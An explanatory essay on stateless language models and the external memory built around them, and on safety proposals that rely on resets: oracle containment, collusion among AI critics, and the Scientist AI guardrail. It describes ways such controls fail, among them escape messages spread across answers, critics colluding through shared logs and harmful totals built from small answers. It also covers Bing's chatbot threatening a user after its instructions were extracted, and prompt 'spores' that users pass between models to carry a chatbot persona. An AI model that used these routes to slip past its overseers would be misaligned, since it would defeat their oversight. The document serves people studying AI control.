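# Stateless AI models and the memory that users and developers build around them

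## What it means for a model to be stateless

A large language model takes text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on their servers, and their customers' software sends text in and gets text back. Each exchange is a call. A model is stateless when its output depends only on its fixed weights (the numbers set during training) and the input of the current call. Text that the model read or wrote in an earlier call affects its next answer only if someone sends it again.

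Most people who use a chatbot never notice that the model doesn't retain earlier messages, because the software around it sends them again. Users and developers have built many such memory aids, such as pasted transcripts, searchable databases, summaries and files of notes. These aids matter for AI safety because some researchers had seen forgetting as a protection, reasoning that a system that starts from nothing each time cannot easily pursue a goal for weeks. How much of that protection remains depends on what the model and the tools around it each retain.

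### One call

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The serving software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until it picks a stop token or the answer reaches its maximum length. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) write the probability of a whole answer as the probability of its first token given the input, times that of the second given the input and the first, and so on.

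During a call, the text so far serves as the model's working memory. The model can write down the result of one step of a calculation and use it in a later step. The server then returns the finished answer to the caller, and the next call starts from the weights and whatever text is sent with it.

A stateless model can still give different answers to the same input. The input determines the probabilities for each next token, but the software usually picks the token at random in proportion to them. If the operator sets the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero and fixes any random seeds, the same input always produces the same answer.

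A stateless model keeps no record of a conversation between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, the programmer has to send the full history with every request. In the guide's example, a greeting takes 12 input tokens and the follow-up takes 30, because the second request repeats the greeting and Claude's reply before the new question. The programmer can also write replies that Claude never produced and send them as its earlier turns, since the model has no record to check them against. In *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, the developer crowecawcaw calls the continuity of a chat an illusion that the surrounding program creates.

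Resending the conversation with every call increases the number of tokens the model has to process. If every turn adds 500 tokens, the hundredth call contains 50,000, and the model processes about 2.5 million across all hundred calls.

A session is one continuous run of calls to the model that share a growing context. It ends when someone discards the context. The scaffold is the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, carries out actions specified in the model's output, such as opening a file or running a command, and stores the output.

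### Weights, window, cache and records

When people say that a model "remembers" something, they may mean any of four things. Asking what would change if each one were deleted helps to distinguish them.

A model cannot exist without its weights, which store what it learned in training, including grammar, facts and habits of reasoning. Each call uses the weights but does not change them. A company can train a later model on saved conversations, so something from an old chat could end up in new weights. OpenAI's policy is not to train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in.

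The context window is the limited amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can read in one call. OpenAI counts the answer and any reasoning that precedes it against the same limit. One 2024 version of its GPT-4o model has a window of 128,000 tokens, of which the answer can take up 16,384. The window starts out empty and holds only text that the caller has supplied or the model has just produced. If a sentence is deleted from the window, the model no longer has it. A larger window allows longer sessions, but its contents are still lost when the session ends.

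A prompt cache is easier to mistake for memory. To process its input, a model has to compute intermediate results for each token, called key-value states, and the results for a given opening stretch of text are the same every time. OpenAI therefore saves them, for at least 30 minutes by default on its recent models, and reuses them when a later request opens with exactly the same tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives minimum lifetimes of five minutes or one hour. By OpenAI's figures, processing a shared opening in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, instead of ten times as much. The model still generates each answer anew, and its input includes the full text with or without the cache. Deleting the cache makes the next call slower and more expensive but loses no information. Caching can leak a small amount of information between users, because someone who submits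 guesses and checks the billing data or response times for cache hits can learn that another user sent the same text earlier. This leak doesn't change the model's input.

Providers may keep records of exchanges with a stateless model, but the model does not read them. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content excluded. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models as requiring 30 days of retention unless the company expressly authorises an exception. Anthropic automatically deletes the material some time after that. Deleting the logs would not change the model's next answer, but anyone investigating misuse would lose the evidence.

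Stored records become memory once software feeds them back into the model. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless" but calls its newer Responses interface stateful, and both descriptions are right. A program can send the identifier of an earlier response instead of resending the conversation. OpenAI's server then supplies the stored history, and the customer pays for all the earlier tokens as input again. Stored responses last 30 days by default, while conversation objects have no such limit. Anthropic is testing a shorter-lived equivalent, in which a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

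The web adopted the same arrangement in the 1990s. HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, is stateless, so a server can answer each request without knowing about any earlier one. Online shops needed to keep track of what was in each customer's basket, so engineers at Netscape, which made an early browser, added the cookie, a short piece of text that a site sends with a page and the browser returns with later requests. Some cookies hold the information itself, much as a resent transcript does, while others hold only an identifier that the site uses to look up the rest in its own database. Cookies let websites recognise returning visitors for years, even though HTTP remained stateless.

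### An errand with a note

In the theory of decision-making a policy is a rule for choosing an action from what one observes. A stateless policy chooses its output y from the present input x alone:

y = f(x)

A scaffold turns this into a loop:

(y, m′) = f(x, m)

Here m is text that the scaffold keeps outside the model and adds to the input, and m′ is the text it will keep for the next round. The model receives x and m as one longer input. The function f never changes, so everything that develops over time is in m. External memory is any store outside the weights that a scaffold or a person writes to and later puts back into the input.

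An example adapted from a test problem in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, shows why m is useful. The paper is about two decades older than today's chatbots. A delivery robot has to fetch a parcel from the mailroom and bring it to the office, with a hallway between the two rooms. The robot's camera shows which of the three places it is in, but the parcel is in a closed compartment, so the hallway looks the same on the way out and on the way back.

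A memoryless policy has to settle on one move for "hallway". If that move is "towards the mailroom", the robot loads the parcel, steps back into the hallway and returns to the mailroom, over and over. With the opposite move, it never reaches the mailroom. Tossing a coin in the hallway does get the parcel delivered eventually, but it takes eight moves on average when four would be enough. The gap grows with distance. If the hallway consists of many identical stretches, so that the trip takes L moves each way, the coin-tossing robot needs 2L² moves on average for the round trip instead of 2L. For a trip of ten moves each way, that is 200 moves instead of 20.

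One written word repairs it:

| Robot sees | Note on arrival | Action | Note on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | fetching | go to the hallway | fetching |
| Hallway | fetching | go to the mailroom | fetching |
| Mailroom | fetching | load the parcel, go to the hallway | returning |
| Hallway | returning | go to the office | returning |
| Office | returning | hand over the parcel | fetching |

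In the version by Peshkin and colleagues, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is full. One bit of memory is enough if the cart sets it at one end and clears it at the other. *Learning from Scarce Experience* tests controllers with different amounts of memory on the same problem. Controllers without memory settled on an inferior routine, and one bit was enough for the best one. More memory was unnecessary, and more complex controllers learned more slowly.

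Peshkin and colleagues compare their approach to leaving a book by the door so as not to forget it. As the book shows, ordinary objects can serve as memory. If the parcel sat in plain view on top of the robot, the hallway would look different on the way back and the robot would not need a note. A half-finished document on a shared drive works the same way for a language model, which can open the file in a new session and see how far the work has got. An agent may therefore still have memory after its notes are taken away.

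Whoever carries m doesn't need to be able to read it. For example, OpenAI encrypts some of its models' reasoning before returning it to the calling program, which sends it back with the next request without decrypting it.

### What a long goal has to carry

The robot could manage with one word because the fixed rule contained everything else. A long-horizon goal, meaning one that takes more steps or time than a single session can hold, usually needs more. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of scaffolds (they call them harnesses), give the example of an agent that has to add a feature to a large body of code, run the tests and submit the change for approval. If the job stretches over several sessions, the later ones need to get hold of:

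- the aim: which feature, and what counts as finished;
- the progress made: which files have changed, which tests pass, what the agent has already tried without success;
- the plan: the steps that remain and their order;
- the constraints: the project's conventions, the budget, the files the agent must leave alone.

The effect of losing information depends on what the agent loses. An agent that has lost track of its progress repeats work, and one without a plan can often make a new one. Without its aim, an agent stalls or does something else. Losing the constraints is a particular problem because the agent can carry on competently and finish the job in a way its user had ruled out. One developer, crowecawcaw, reports a similar experience from 2025, in coding sessions where a summary had replaced the full history. The original prompt, the specific constraints and the contents of the files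 were lost, and the agents often needed the prompt again.

The same list applies to a goal that nobody assigned. A model working against its operators over several weeks would also have to carry its plan and a record of its progress from one session to the next. It might not need to carry the goal if training had put it into the weights, which every session shares.

### A universal computer made of prompts

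In theory, a fixed model with an external memory can compute anything that any computer can. Schuurmans (2023) proved this for one model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Without external memory, a deterministic model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine that can distinguish only a fixed number of situations and so cannot check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula. A Turing machine adds an unlimited tape that it reads and writes one symbol at a time. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine, so it can run any algorithm.

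Schuurmans used the language model as the processor and a simple table of names and values as the memory. One entry in the table, "op", holds the next prompt. In each cycle, a short program fetches that prompt, fills its placeholders with values from the table, and sends it to the model. The program then finds any passages in the answer that assign a value to a name and stores those values in the table. One of them is usually a new prompt for "op", so the model's answer also determines its next instruction. The cycle repeats until "op" contains the word "halt". Schuurmans kept the program's text processing simple enough for a finite automaton, so that the system's computing power could not come from that processing.

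Schuurmans imitated a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1, which Neary and Woods had published in 2009, and wrote one prompt for each state. In state A, for example, if the machine reads 0, it writes 0, moves one square to the right and goes into state B. If it reads 1, it writes 1, moves right and stays in A. The prompt for A gives worked examples and then states this rule as a conditional instruction, and the program fills in the symbol at the current position. If the machine is on square 42 and reads 0, the correct answer makes the program store 0 under the name "42", raise the position to 43 and load the prompt for B.

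The machine's fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state ignores its symbol, which leaves 29 different prompts to check. Schuurmans ran all of them at temperature zero, and the model answered every one correctly. Each step of any computation on this machine uses one of these prompts, and the same prompt always gets the same answer, so the system follows the Turing machine exactly for as long as it runs.

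In 2024, Schuurmans and colleagues wrote that relying on a program to parse the model's answers weakened Schuurmans's earlier result, and they removed it. In their new construction, the model reads a short stretch at the front of a long string, its output is added to the far end, and the window moves along by one symbol. They proved that 2,027 rules of this kind suffice for a universal computer and found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. They call this model "unaided", which seems a little generous, since the string can be far longer than the window and something outside the model has to store the part it is not reading.

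Neither proof shows that a model with a notebook will work reliably. Both assume unlimited storage and perfect copying. Schuurmans could test 29 inputs one by one, but an agent at work keeps meeting inputs that nobody has tried. Even those 29 took some effort. Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour "brittle", did not succeed with every model, and could not get reliable answers to instructions with an "else" branch. Models have improved so much since 2023 that these failures are weak evidence about current ones. A universal machine also needs a program on its tape to do anything useful, and for an agent with a long-term goal, much of that program is its notes.

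Small errors accumulate, too. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, completes 1,000 steps without an error in about 37% of attempts, and 10,000 steps in about one attempt in 22,000. Real agents catch and repair some of their mistakes, but a later session can repair only those it can detect from the notes or the state of the work itself.

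## Proposals to reset an AI after every answer

A stateless model can follow a plan for weeks only if something outside the model stores the plan. Years before chatbots became common, several researchers saw this as an advantage and proposed building powerful AI without lasting memory. Their main method was to reset the system to its starting state, so that nothing from earlier use remained inside it.

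Most of these proposals were meant for an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. An oracle can do harm even without robot arms or an internet connection, because people read its answers and act on them. A clever enough oracle might persuade its keepers to release it, or recommend a plan whose side effects lead to its release.

### Bargains and practice

The philosopher Toby Ord made an early proposal to reset an AI after every answer. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discuss it in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a paper on how to contain an oracle. Their oracle runs for a limited time, reads a question and writes an answer, and the operators reset it before the next run.

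The reset prevents long-term deals. Suppose a hospital asks for a cure, and the oracle offers half of it today and the other half next month, in exchange for an internet connection in between. Next month's oracle will have no record of the promise, so the hospital has no reason to expect the second half. The reset also keeps the oracle from learning, over repeated conversations with the same person, which arguments work on that person.

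Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call resetting an oracle a narrow precaution against a narrow danger, unlike physical security, which guards against many dangers. A reset offers no protection against a single answer that is harmful by itself. It also makes the oracle less efficient and more likely to misunderstand questions, because the oracle can't remember earlier conversations. And it doesn't work if the oracle can infer the content of those conversations from what it observes. From a question that begins "Since the second trial failed as well", for example, it could infer that two trials have failed.

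The same paper allows operators to add material to the oracle's read-only database between runs, including the oracle's earlier answers. If those answers include the offer of half a cure, the next oracle can read it and keep the promise. The argument that resets prevent deals then fails, because it depends on the oracle forgetting them. The argument that resets prevent the oracle from learning through practice holds up slightly better, because a later run would also need the person's replies to learn what worked. Chat transcripts, which users later copied by hand from one conversation to the next, contain both the answers and the replies.

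### A reward that ends with the answer

Ord's reset limits what an oracle knows. Five years later, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) examined what an oracle gains from its answers in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The paper deliberately assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, always picks the output that brings the most reward, and has at least one possible output that would lead to its release and the highest reward of all. Without safeguards, the oracle would choose that output.

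One of the two proposed remedies is the low-bandwidth oracle. The operators draw up a list of permitted answers, short enough that no item on it could be an escape message. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If the question is which share will do best over the coming week, the list could contain companies. After a week, the operators give the AI a reward based on how its chosen share ranked, then end the episode. With 32 companies on the list, the reward is 1 for naming the best performer, and each place lower in the ranking reduces it by 1/31, down to 0 for the worst.

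Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that this reward be episodic, meaning that it depends only on what happens within one question or task. If the reward depended on a whole series of answers, an oracle could choose answers that are harmless individually but together form an escape message. Even if the operators had made sure that none of the 32 possible five-bit messages was dangerous, they would not have checked the 1,024 combinations of two messages in a row, or the more than a quadrillion combinations of ten.

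Two oracles can together produce the same result. In the paper's example, a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the operators ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check the first half, give the reward and shut down the first oracle before they start the second. If they can check the halves only together, neither reward has been given when someone reads the complete message, and both oracles gain if that message gets them released.

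An episode can be much longer than a call. The oracle names a share in a moment, but its reward depends on a week of events. If operators ask ten more questions before the week ends, they have eleven overlapping episodes, even if they reset the oracle after each answer.

Some programs paste the old answers into each new question. If the operators settle every reward first, the oracle has more information but still gains nothing by continuing a plan, so the central step of the argument holds. The safety check on the list no longer holds, because it covered single messages and the program combines them into longer ones. A dangerous combination could still come about only by accident if all rewards are settled. If rewards are still open, pasting increases the danger because the second oracle no longer has to guess what the first one wrote.

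The other remedy, the counterfactual oracle, can write answers of any length. In most runs the operators switch it off with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote. Now and then a random "erasure" hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system waits for the event in question and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R′ = I × R

where R is the score for accuracy and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Since all the reward comes from runs in which nobody reads the answer, manipulating the reader earns nothing. If the score is the negative squared error, the best answer is the value to expect in a world where the answer stays hidden.

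Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network and an invented market of 26 companies, in which publishing a forecast changed the outcome. A company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast, so a company on course for a profit of 6, with a forecast of 6, made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in runs where its forecast was erased, but not in runs where it was published. The design gets its safety by having the network predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, which makes the forecast less useful when publishing it would change the outcome.

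Published answers can appear in later questions without harming this oracle's incentive, since the reward for those runs is already fixed at zero. But if an erased answer gets from a log file into a later question, the condition that nobody reads it has failed. It can then influence the next answer, and through it the world, while its own reward is still undecided. A similar problem can arise without a log if operators who lose an answer to an erasure put the same question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle might anticipate it and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

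### Memory and motive

Having no memory is different from having no motive beyond the episode, although either can make a system appear to respond only to the present. A system has memory if information from earlier episodes reaches it, whether from inside the system or through notes that a scaffold adds to its input. It has a motive beyond the episode if its choice of answer depends on which later events that answer would cause. A reset removes memory, and an episodic objective is meant to remove the motive.

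Machine translation shows that a system can have memory without a motive to plan ahead. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, uses it as an example of a bounded task. He points out that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating a given sentence, and that more intelligence would not widen that goal. Suppose a publisher uses such a system to translate a forty-chapter novel and adds a growing glossary to every request, so that a character's nickname stays the same throughout. The glossary gives the system a memory that lasts for months, but the system's training still concerned only the sentence at hand and gave it no reason to choose a word in chapter 3 for the sake of something in chapter 30.

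Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, analyse a game in which a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each round. Before each move, a forecaster sees the marker's position and publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right. The forecast then sets the actual probability, within limits of 25% and 75%, so any forecast within those limits is correct.

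A forecaster with no memory could announce 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10, and 25% whenever it is to the right. All its forecasts would be accurate, yet the marker would drift to 10, in 20 moves on average if it started at 0, and then stay close by. The forecaster isn't given its old answers. It sees only the present state of the world, which those answers helped to shape. Similarly, the delivery robot would have needed no note if the parcel had been in plain view.

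Removing memory blocks a long plan only if the plan's progress leaves no visible trace. Removing the motive would block the plan even if the model had a full set of notes, so it is the better protection where it is possible. It is harder to verify, however, because an operator can find and delete a file of notes, but nobody can yet inspect a large network and identify everything that influences its choices. Evidence about motives therefore has to come from reasoning about the training and from tests of behaviour.

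### Critics with no shared history

Drexler applied forgetting to a different problem, collusion among AI systems. One hope for controlling superintelligent systems is to have them check one another, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults. A common objection is that they would collude against the people in charge. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile and that ordinary engineering tends to disrupt it.

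In Drexler's account, collusion is easier if there are few participants, if they resemble one another, and if the scheme works even when some refuse to join. It also helps if they decide repeatedly, can observe one another's actions, and all know that these conditions hold. Developers have good reasons to arrange the opposite. Several different proposers and critics give better answers than a single system, and each needs only the information for its own task. Developers also apply the same fixed version of a system to many problems. Drexler reasons that such a version has no memory, so its work amounts to a series of "history-blind, single-move decisions".

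A textbook game in which two systems review each other's work shows why history matters. If both keep quiet about the errors they find, each gets 2 points, and if both report them, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a system gets more points by reporting, whatever the other does.

If the two systems meet repeatedly, with no known last round, and can see what happened before, each can keep quiet for as long as the other does and report in every round after a betrayal. Over ten rounds, mutual silence earns each system 20 points. A system that reports in the first round gets 3 points, then 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12. Without a record of past rounds, neither system can punish a betrayal, and reporting is again the better choice.

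The weak step is inferring that a "fixed" model is also "memory-free". In the loop described earlier, the function f never changes, but the notes m keep growing. If a scaffold gives every critic a log of past reviews, their single moves become a repeated game again. If the log also describes the whole project, the critics learn the general circumstances that Drexler's design would normally keep from them.

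The rest of the argument does not depend on forgetting. If one honest critic is enough to expose a deception, that remains true when every system has a log, and having logs does not make different systems alike. Drexler uses the same point to answer an extreme version of the objection, in which superintelligent systems infer one another's existence and coordinate without communicating. Such systems, Drexler replies, would also infer that critics unlike themselves exist and recognise that collusion is risky. The strength of this reply depends on how different the systems are. A company that fills every role with copies of one model and gives them all the same log keeps very little of the protection.

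Drexler separately argues that an AI with a task of limited scope and duration would waste effort by pursuing resources or self-preservation over the long term, and that developers can train systems not to plan beyond the task. People who worry about advanced AI often expect it to pursue both, because they help with almost any goal. Drexler's argument would hold even if old answers returned to the system, provided that the tasks stay short. Forgetting has limits even in Drexler's own scheme. Developers collect data across many tasks and use it to upgrade the services, so the next version may have learned from what an earlier instance did.

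### A fresh instance for every question

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most explicit ban on carrying anything over from one answer to the next. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. Scientists could use it for research, and operators could use it to check the actions of less trustworthy systems.

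An agent usually has an internal state that stores its goals, its own attributes and its situation in the world, and that changes with each observation. Under the Scientist AI proposal, the AI should have no such state, because it gives an agent situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, and may lead to hidden goals. Each query goes to a "fresh instance", and the same query always gets the same result. If part of the system processes a long input step by step and carries a state along, that part starts from scratch with the next query.

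Bengio and colleagues note that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into its next query could turn it into an agent, which they want to avoid at least where the system is meant to stay purely non-agentic. Their rule that the output depends only on the present query would still hold, because that query would now include the old answers, but the rule would no longer ensure that nothing persists between queries. To have the intended effect, it must also cover what people and programs put into a query, and no property of the model can enforce that.

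It is less clear whether the loop by itself produces an agent. Bengio and colleagues define agency by three pillars: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want a system that has intelligence without the other two. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues use the same pillars and count memory as part of intelligence. On that view, giving a diary to a predictor with no preferences only makes it better informed. This seems more accurate than the warning about feeding outputs back, and it fits the case of the translator with the glossary. The diary becomes dangerous if the system already has a motive that the diary could serve.

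Bengio and colleagues also consider a hidden agent that receives no old answers and tries to rebuild its situational awareness from the wording of the question. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had seen the same weakness in the Ord reset. The simplest safeguard is to leave any reference to the AI out of the query. If that is impossible, the query can specify a hypothetical world in which the AI is cut off from its environment and its answer has no effect.

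Feeding a system's earlier answers back to it weakens both safeguards. The simple safeguard fails because a transcript of those answers refers to the system. The hypothetical one still works in principle, but only if its condition is possible. The probability of an event under some condition is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, this becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent could then pick the answer that suits it. A query comes close to such a contradiction if it quotes a month of the system's advice and what people did about it, then stipulates that the system has never affected anything.

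### What the newer design relies on

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is developing the Scientist AI. The 2026 paper describes the design mathematically. The core of the design is a Predictor, a function that takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability that y is true. The paper still defines this function as stateless, with no writable memory that lasts from one query to the next. But statelessness now plays a smaller role. Bengio and colleagues describe it as "a further mitigation" against strategies that need a persistent state, and they base most of their argument on motive.

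The main requirement is consequence invariance. Training may reward the Predictor for matching what the data support, but never for what happens in the world after someone reads a prediction. In the marker game, an invariant forecaster that leans right at position 5 must lean left by the same amount at position −5. The condition excludes the forecaster that steers towards 10, because it leans right at both positions. It still allows a forecaster that steers towards 0, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They require this symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors anyway.

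Their central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It is at most the product of two quantities:

- the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with a similar training loss, before training begins;
- the largest factor by which training could raise that share.

Nobody can currently calculate either quantity directly, so the case that they are small relies largely on informal reasoning. The main reason is that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens the messages of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If 1% of comparable Predictors made each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

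They present the figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, which would be a poor assumption because errors in a neural network tend to occur together. A tendency to underrate gradual harm could affect all 10,000 judgements. It would be in the weights, which every fresh instance shares, so the Predictor could make the same mistake with every user without remembering any of them.

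The return of old answers barely weakens this argument, because it never depended on keeping them out. Bengio and colleagues even allow the context for a harm estimate to include the history of past queries. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, research director Iulian Serban describes a Scientist AI that examines the actions, responses and history of other AI systems and blocks those likely to cause harm.

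Checking each answer separately is more vulnerable. Before the system releases a prediction, a guardrail estimates how likely a specified harm is if the user sees the prediction and if the user gets nothing. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, and the user receives the output "noprediction".

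Answers that each pass such a check can be harmful in combination, as could messages from Armstrong and O'Rourke's safe list. The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the harm occurs divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose it blocks any answer that adds 0.02 or more, and a user collects a thousand answers that each add 0.01. If the increases add up, the total is 10, which raises the probability of harm from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable answers could combine in this way, and their safety case has to assume that the whole series stays within its limit. They suggest a fixed allowance per answer or a running risk budget, and leave resets after each episode to future work.

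A guardrail that resets after every query cannot distinguish the first answer in a series from the thousandth, whereas one with access to a log could keep a running total. The log would also help a predictor with a hidden motive keep track of its plan, though it would help an honest predictor detect that someone else has such a plan.

The newer design also allows the loop but moves it outside the Predictor. A scaffold may call an untrusted agent as well as the guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues note that the whole system may then be agentic even if the Predictor is not. LawZero wants any such agency to be in explicit code that people can audit. Observations made after deployment can also enter the larger dataset for a later training run as ordinary records. The proof covers a single Predictor, not agents that developers build on top of it. LawZero says its current research aims to extend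 the design to such agents.

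## Transcripts and prompts that users carry from chat to chat

The simplest way to undo a reset is to send the old text again. Chat programs do this automatically within a conversation. Between conversations, users have done it themselves by pasting in a transcript, a page of notes or a prompt that a stranger posted online.

### Resending the conversation

In an example from the University of Cambridge's programming guide *Keeping track of information*, a program gets an answer from a model and then sends only a follow-up question, "Can you tell more about point 1?" The model's reply is a question about which point 1 is meant, because the program didn't resend the earlier exchange. To fix this, the program keeps a list of all the questions and answers, adds the new question at the end and sends the whole list. Chat products do the same and put the company's standing instructions in front.

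The cost of this grows faster than the conversation. In the earlier example of a hundred turns of 500 tokens each, the calls together read

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 500 × 5,050 = 2,525,000 tokens,

although the conversation itself is only 50,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total, to about 10 million. Caching lowers the price but not the number of tokens.

This surprises some programmers. In *Conversation context and quadratic billing*, on OpenAI's developer forum, nir.01 could hardly believe that no mechanism prevented it. Other members replied that this was how it worked, and one suggested resending only the last five messages. If a program keeps only the last five turns, no call in the example reads more than 2,500 tokens, and the total falls to 245,000, about a tenth of the original.

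Long conversations eventually have to be cut to fit the model's context window. At 500 tokens a turn, a window of 128,000 tokens is full after 256 turns. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to estimate the input length before each call and, if it is too long, to keep fewer recent messages or shorten the summary of older ones. Dropping the oldest messages is simple, but people often state their requirements at the start. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in the first message and then plans a week of dinners may get a recipe with almonds once that message is dropped. Some products instead summarise the older part, as Claude has done since November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

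A user can continue an old conversation in a new chat by pasting in the transcript, but every later call then includes it. If the transcript is 50,000 tokens long and the next ten turns add 500 tokens each, the model reads a total of 527,500 tokens over those turns. With a 500-token note instead, the total is 32,500. People who carry text between chats therefore have a reason to shorten it, and they have to decide what to leave out.

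### Notes for a storyteller

Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, were making such decisions years before ChatGPT. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, released a version based on OpenAI's GPT-2 in December 2019, and his company, Latitude, added one based on GPT-3 in 2020. The player typed an action and the model continued the story. GPT-2 could process only 1,024 tokens at a time and GPT-3 only 2,048, so the beginning of an adventure dropped out of the input after a few pages, and the model could then describe a companion who had died early in the story as still alive.

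Latitude gave players text fields that the game copied into the model's input. The game included the "Memory" text at every turn, ahead of the recent story. It put the "Author's Note" just before the latest lines, where it strongly affected style. It added a "World Info" entry only when one of that entry's keywords appeared in the recent text.

Suppose an entry under "Marta" records that the innkeeper is the queen's sister. The game loads the entry only if the latest lines mention Marta by name. If they mention only "the innkeeper", the model may invent a different family for her. The notes also took space from the story. With 300 tokens of notes, a GPT-2 player had at most 724 left for recent events and the model's continuation.

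In the loop from the start of this account, (y, m′) = f(x, m), the player wrote m′, so the player alone decided what the game kept and could delete an unwanted plot turn. But the player also had to notice when a note was out of date. If the notes still described a bridge that had burned down earlier in the story, the model was likely to let a character walk across it.

### Bing and the public web

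Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept nothing between conversations when it launched in February 2023, but it could search the web, where users were publishing their conversations with it.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got the chatbot to print its confidential instructions, including its internal name, Sydney, and posted them on Twitter. Days later, he asked it in a new chat what it knew about him. The chatbot searched the web, found the posts and treated him as an enemy. In the introduction to an interview with the AI safety researcher Robert Kralisch about language models, Petillo recalls that the chatbot threatened a user after learning his name and recognising him as a red-team tester, someone who probes a system for weaknesses.

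Bing's chatbot wrote the text, a user published it, the search engine indexed it, and a later search put it into the input of a new chat. Transcripts of whole conversations came back to the chatbot in the same way. None of this required Microsoft to build a memory. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that a reset fails if an oracle can infer its earlier conversations from what it observes, and Bing's chatbot could read its own directly.

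The web was a patchy memory. It contained only the conversations people thought worth publishing, which tended to be the strangest, and the chatbot read them only if a search returned them. A model that reads mostly strange transcripts gets a distorted picture of how it usually behaves and may continue in the same style.

Kralisch also writes that the chatbot would reveal the name Sydney to users but often responded angrily when a user mentioned it first in a new conversation. In such cases the user carried the name into the chat, and the chatbot had no record of having revealed it.

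Microsoft first responded to the chatbot's behaviour by limiting the length of conversations. This reduced how far a single chat could drift, but the published transcripts stayed online. Microsoft could have removed them from the chatbot's search results, but it would have had to recognise each copy, including excerpts in news articles.

### Seeds and spores

By 2025, some users were saving text to bring back a chatbot's character. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who believed that a conscious being had awakened in their chatbot. They were attached to a persona, a character with its own name and manner that the model plays through a conversation. The personas resembled one another, often sharing a fascination with spirals, and nearly all could be traced to ChatGPT, probably to its GPT-4o model.

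Users shared short prompts, known as seeds, meant to call up a persona of this general type. They also made what Lopez calls spores, collections of information about one persona, so that it could continue elsewhere. Some wrote guides that people without technical skills could follow to make spores. Most users kept their spores to themselves, but a few distributed them widely.

A spore works because a language model continues the text it is given. If the input describes a character's name, history and opinions and includes samples of its writing, many models will continue in the same voice, even if they didn't first produce the character. Lopez found it fairly common for users to move a persona to another model, and the chatbot often seemed to have suggested the move. The new model has to invent anything the description leaves out, so the result is closer to a new performance of the character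 than to a continuation of the conversation.

Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they produced a persona with the right tone about half the time. Lopez also tested strings of emojis and alchemical symbols, which seemed to serve as miniature spores, by asking several models to translate one such message and telling them only that it was intended for an AI. Several of the translations shared a few themes, such as freedom of thought and the need for community, but differed in almost everything else. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly found no meaning. Lopez judged that the symbols conveyed something, but not accurately. The shared themes are weak evidence of a private code, because the message included pictures of chains and people hugging.

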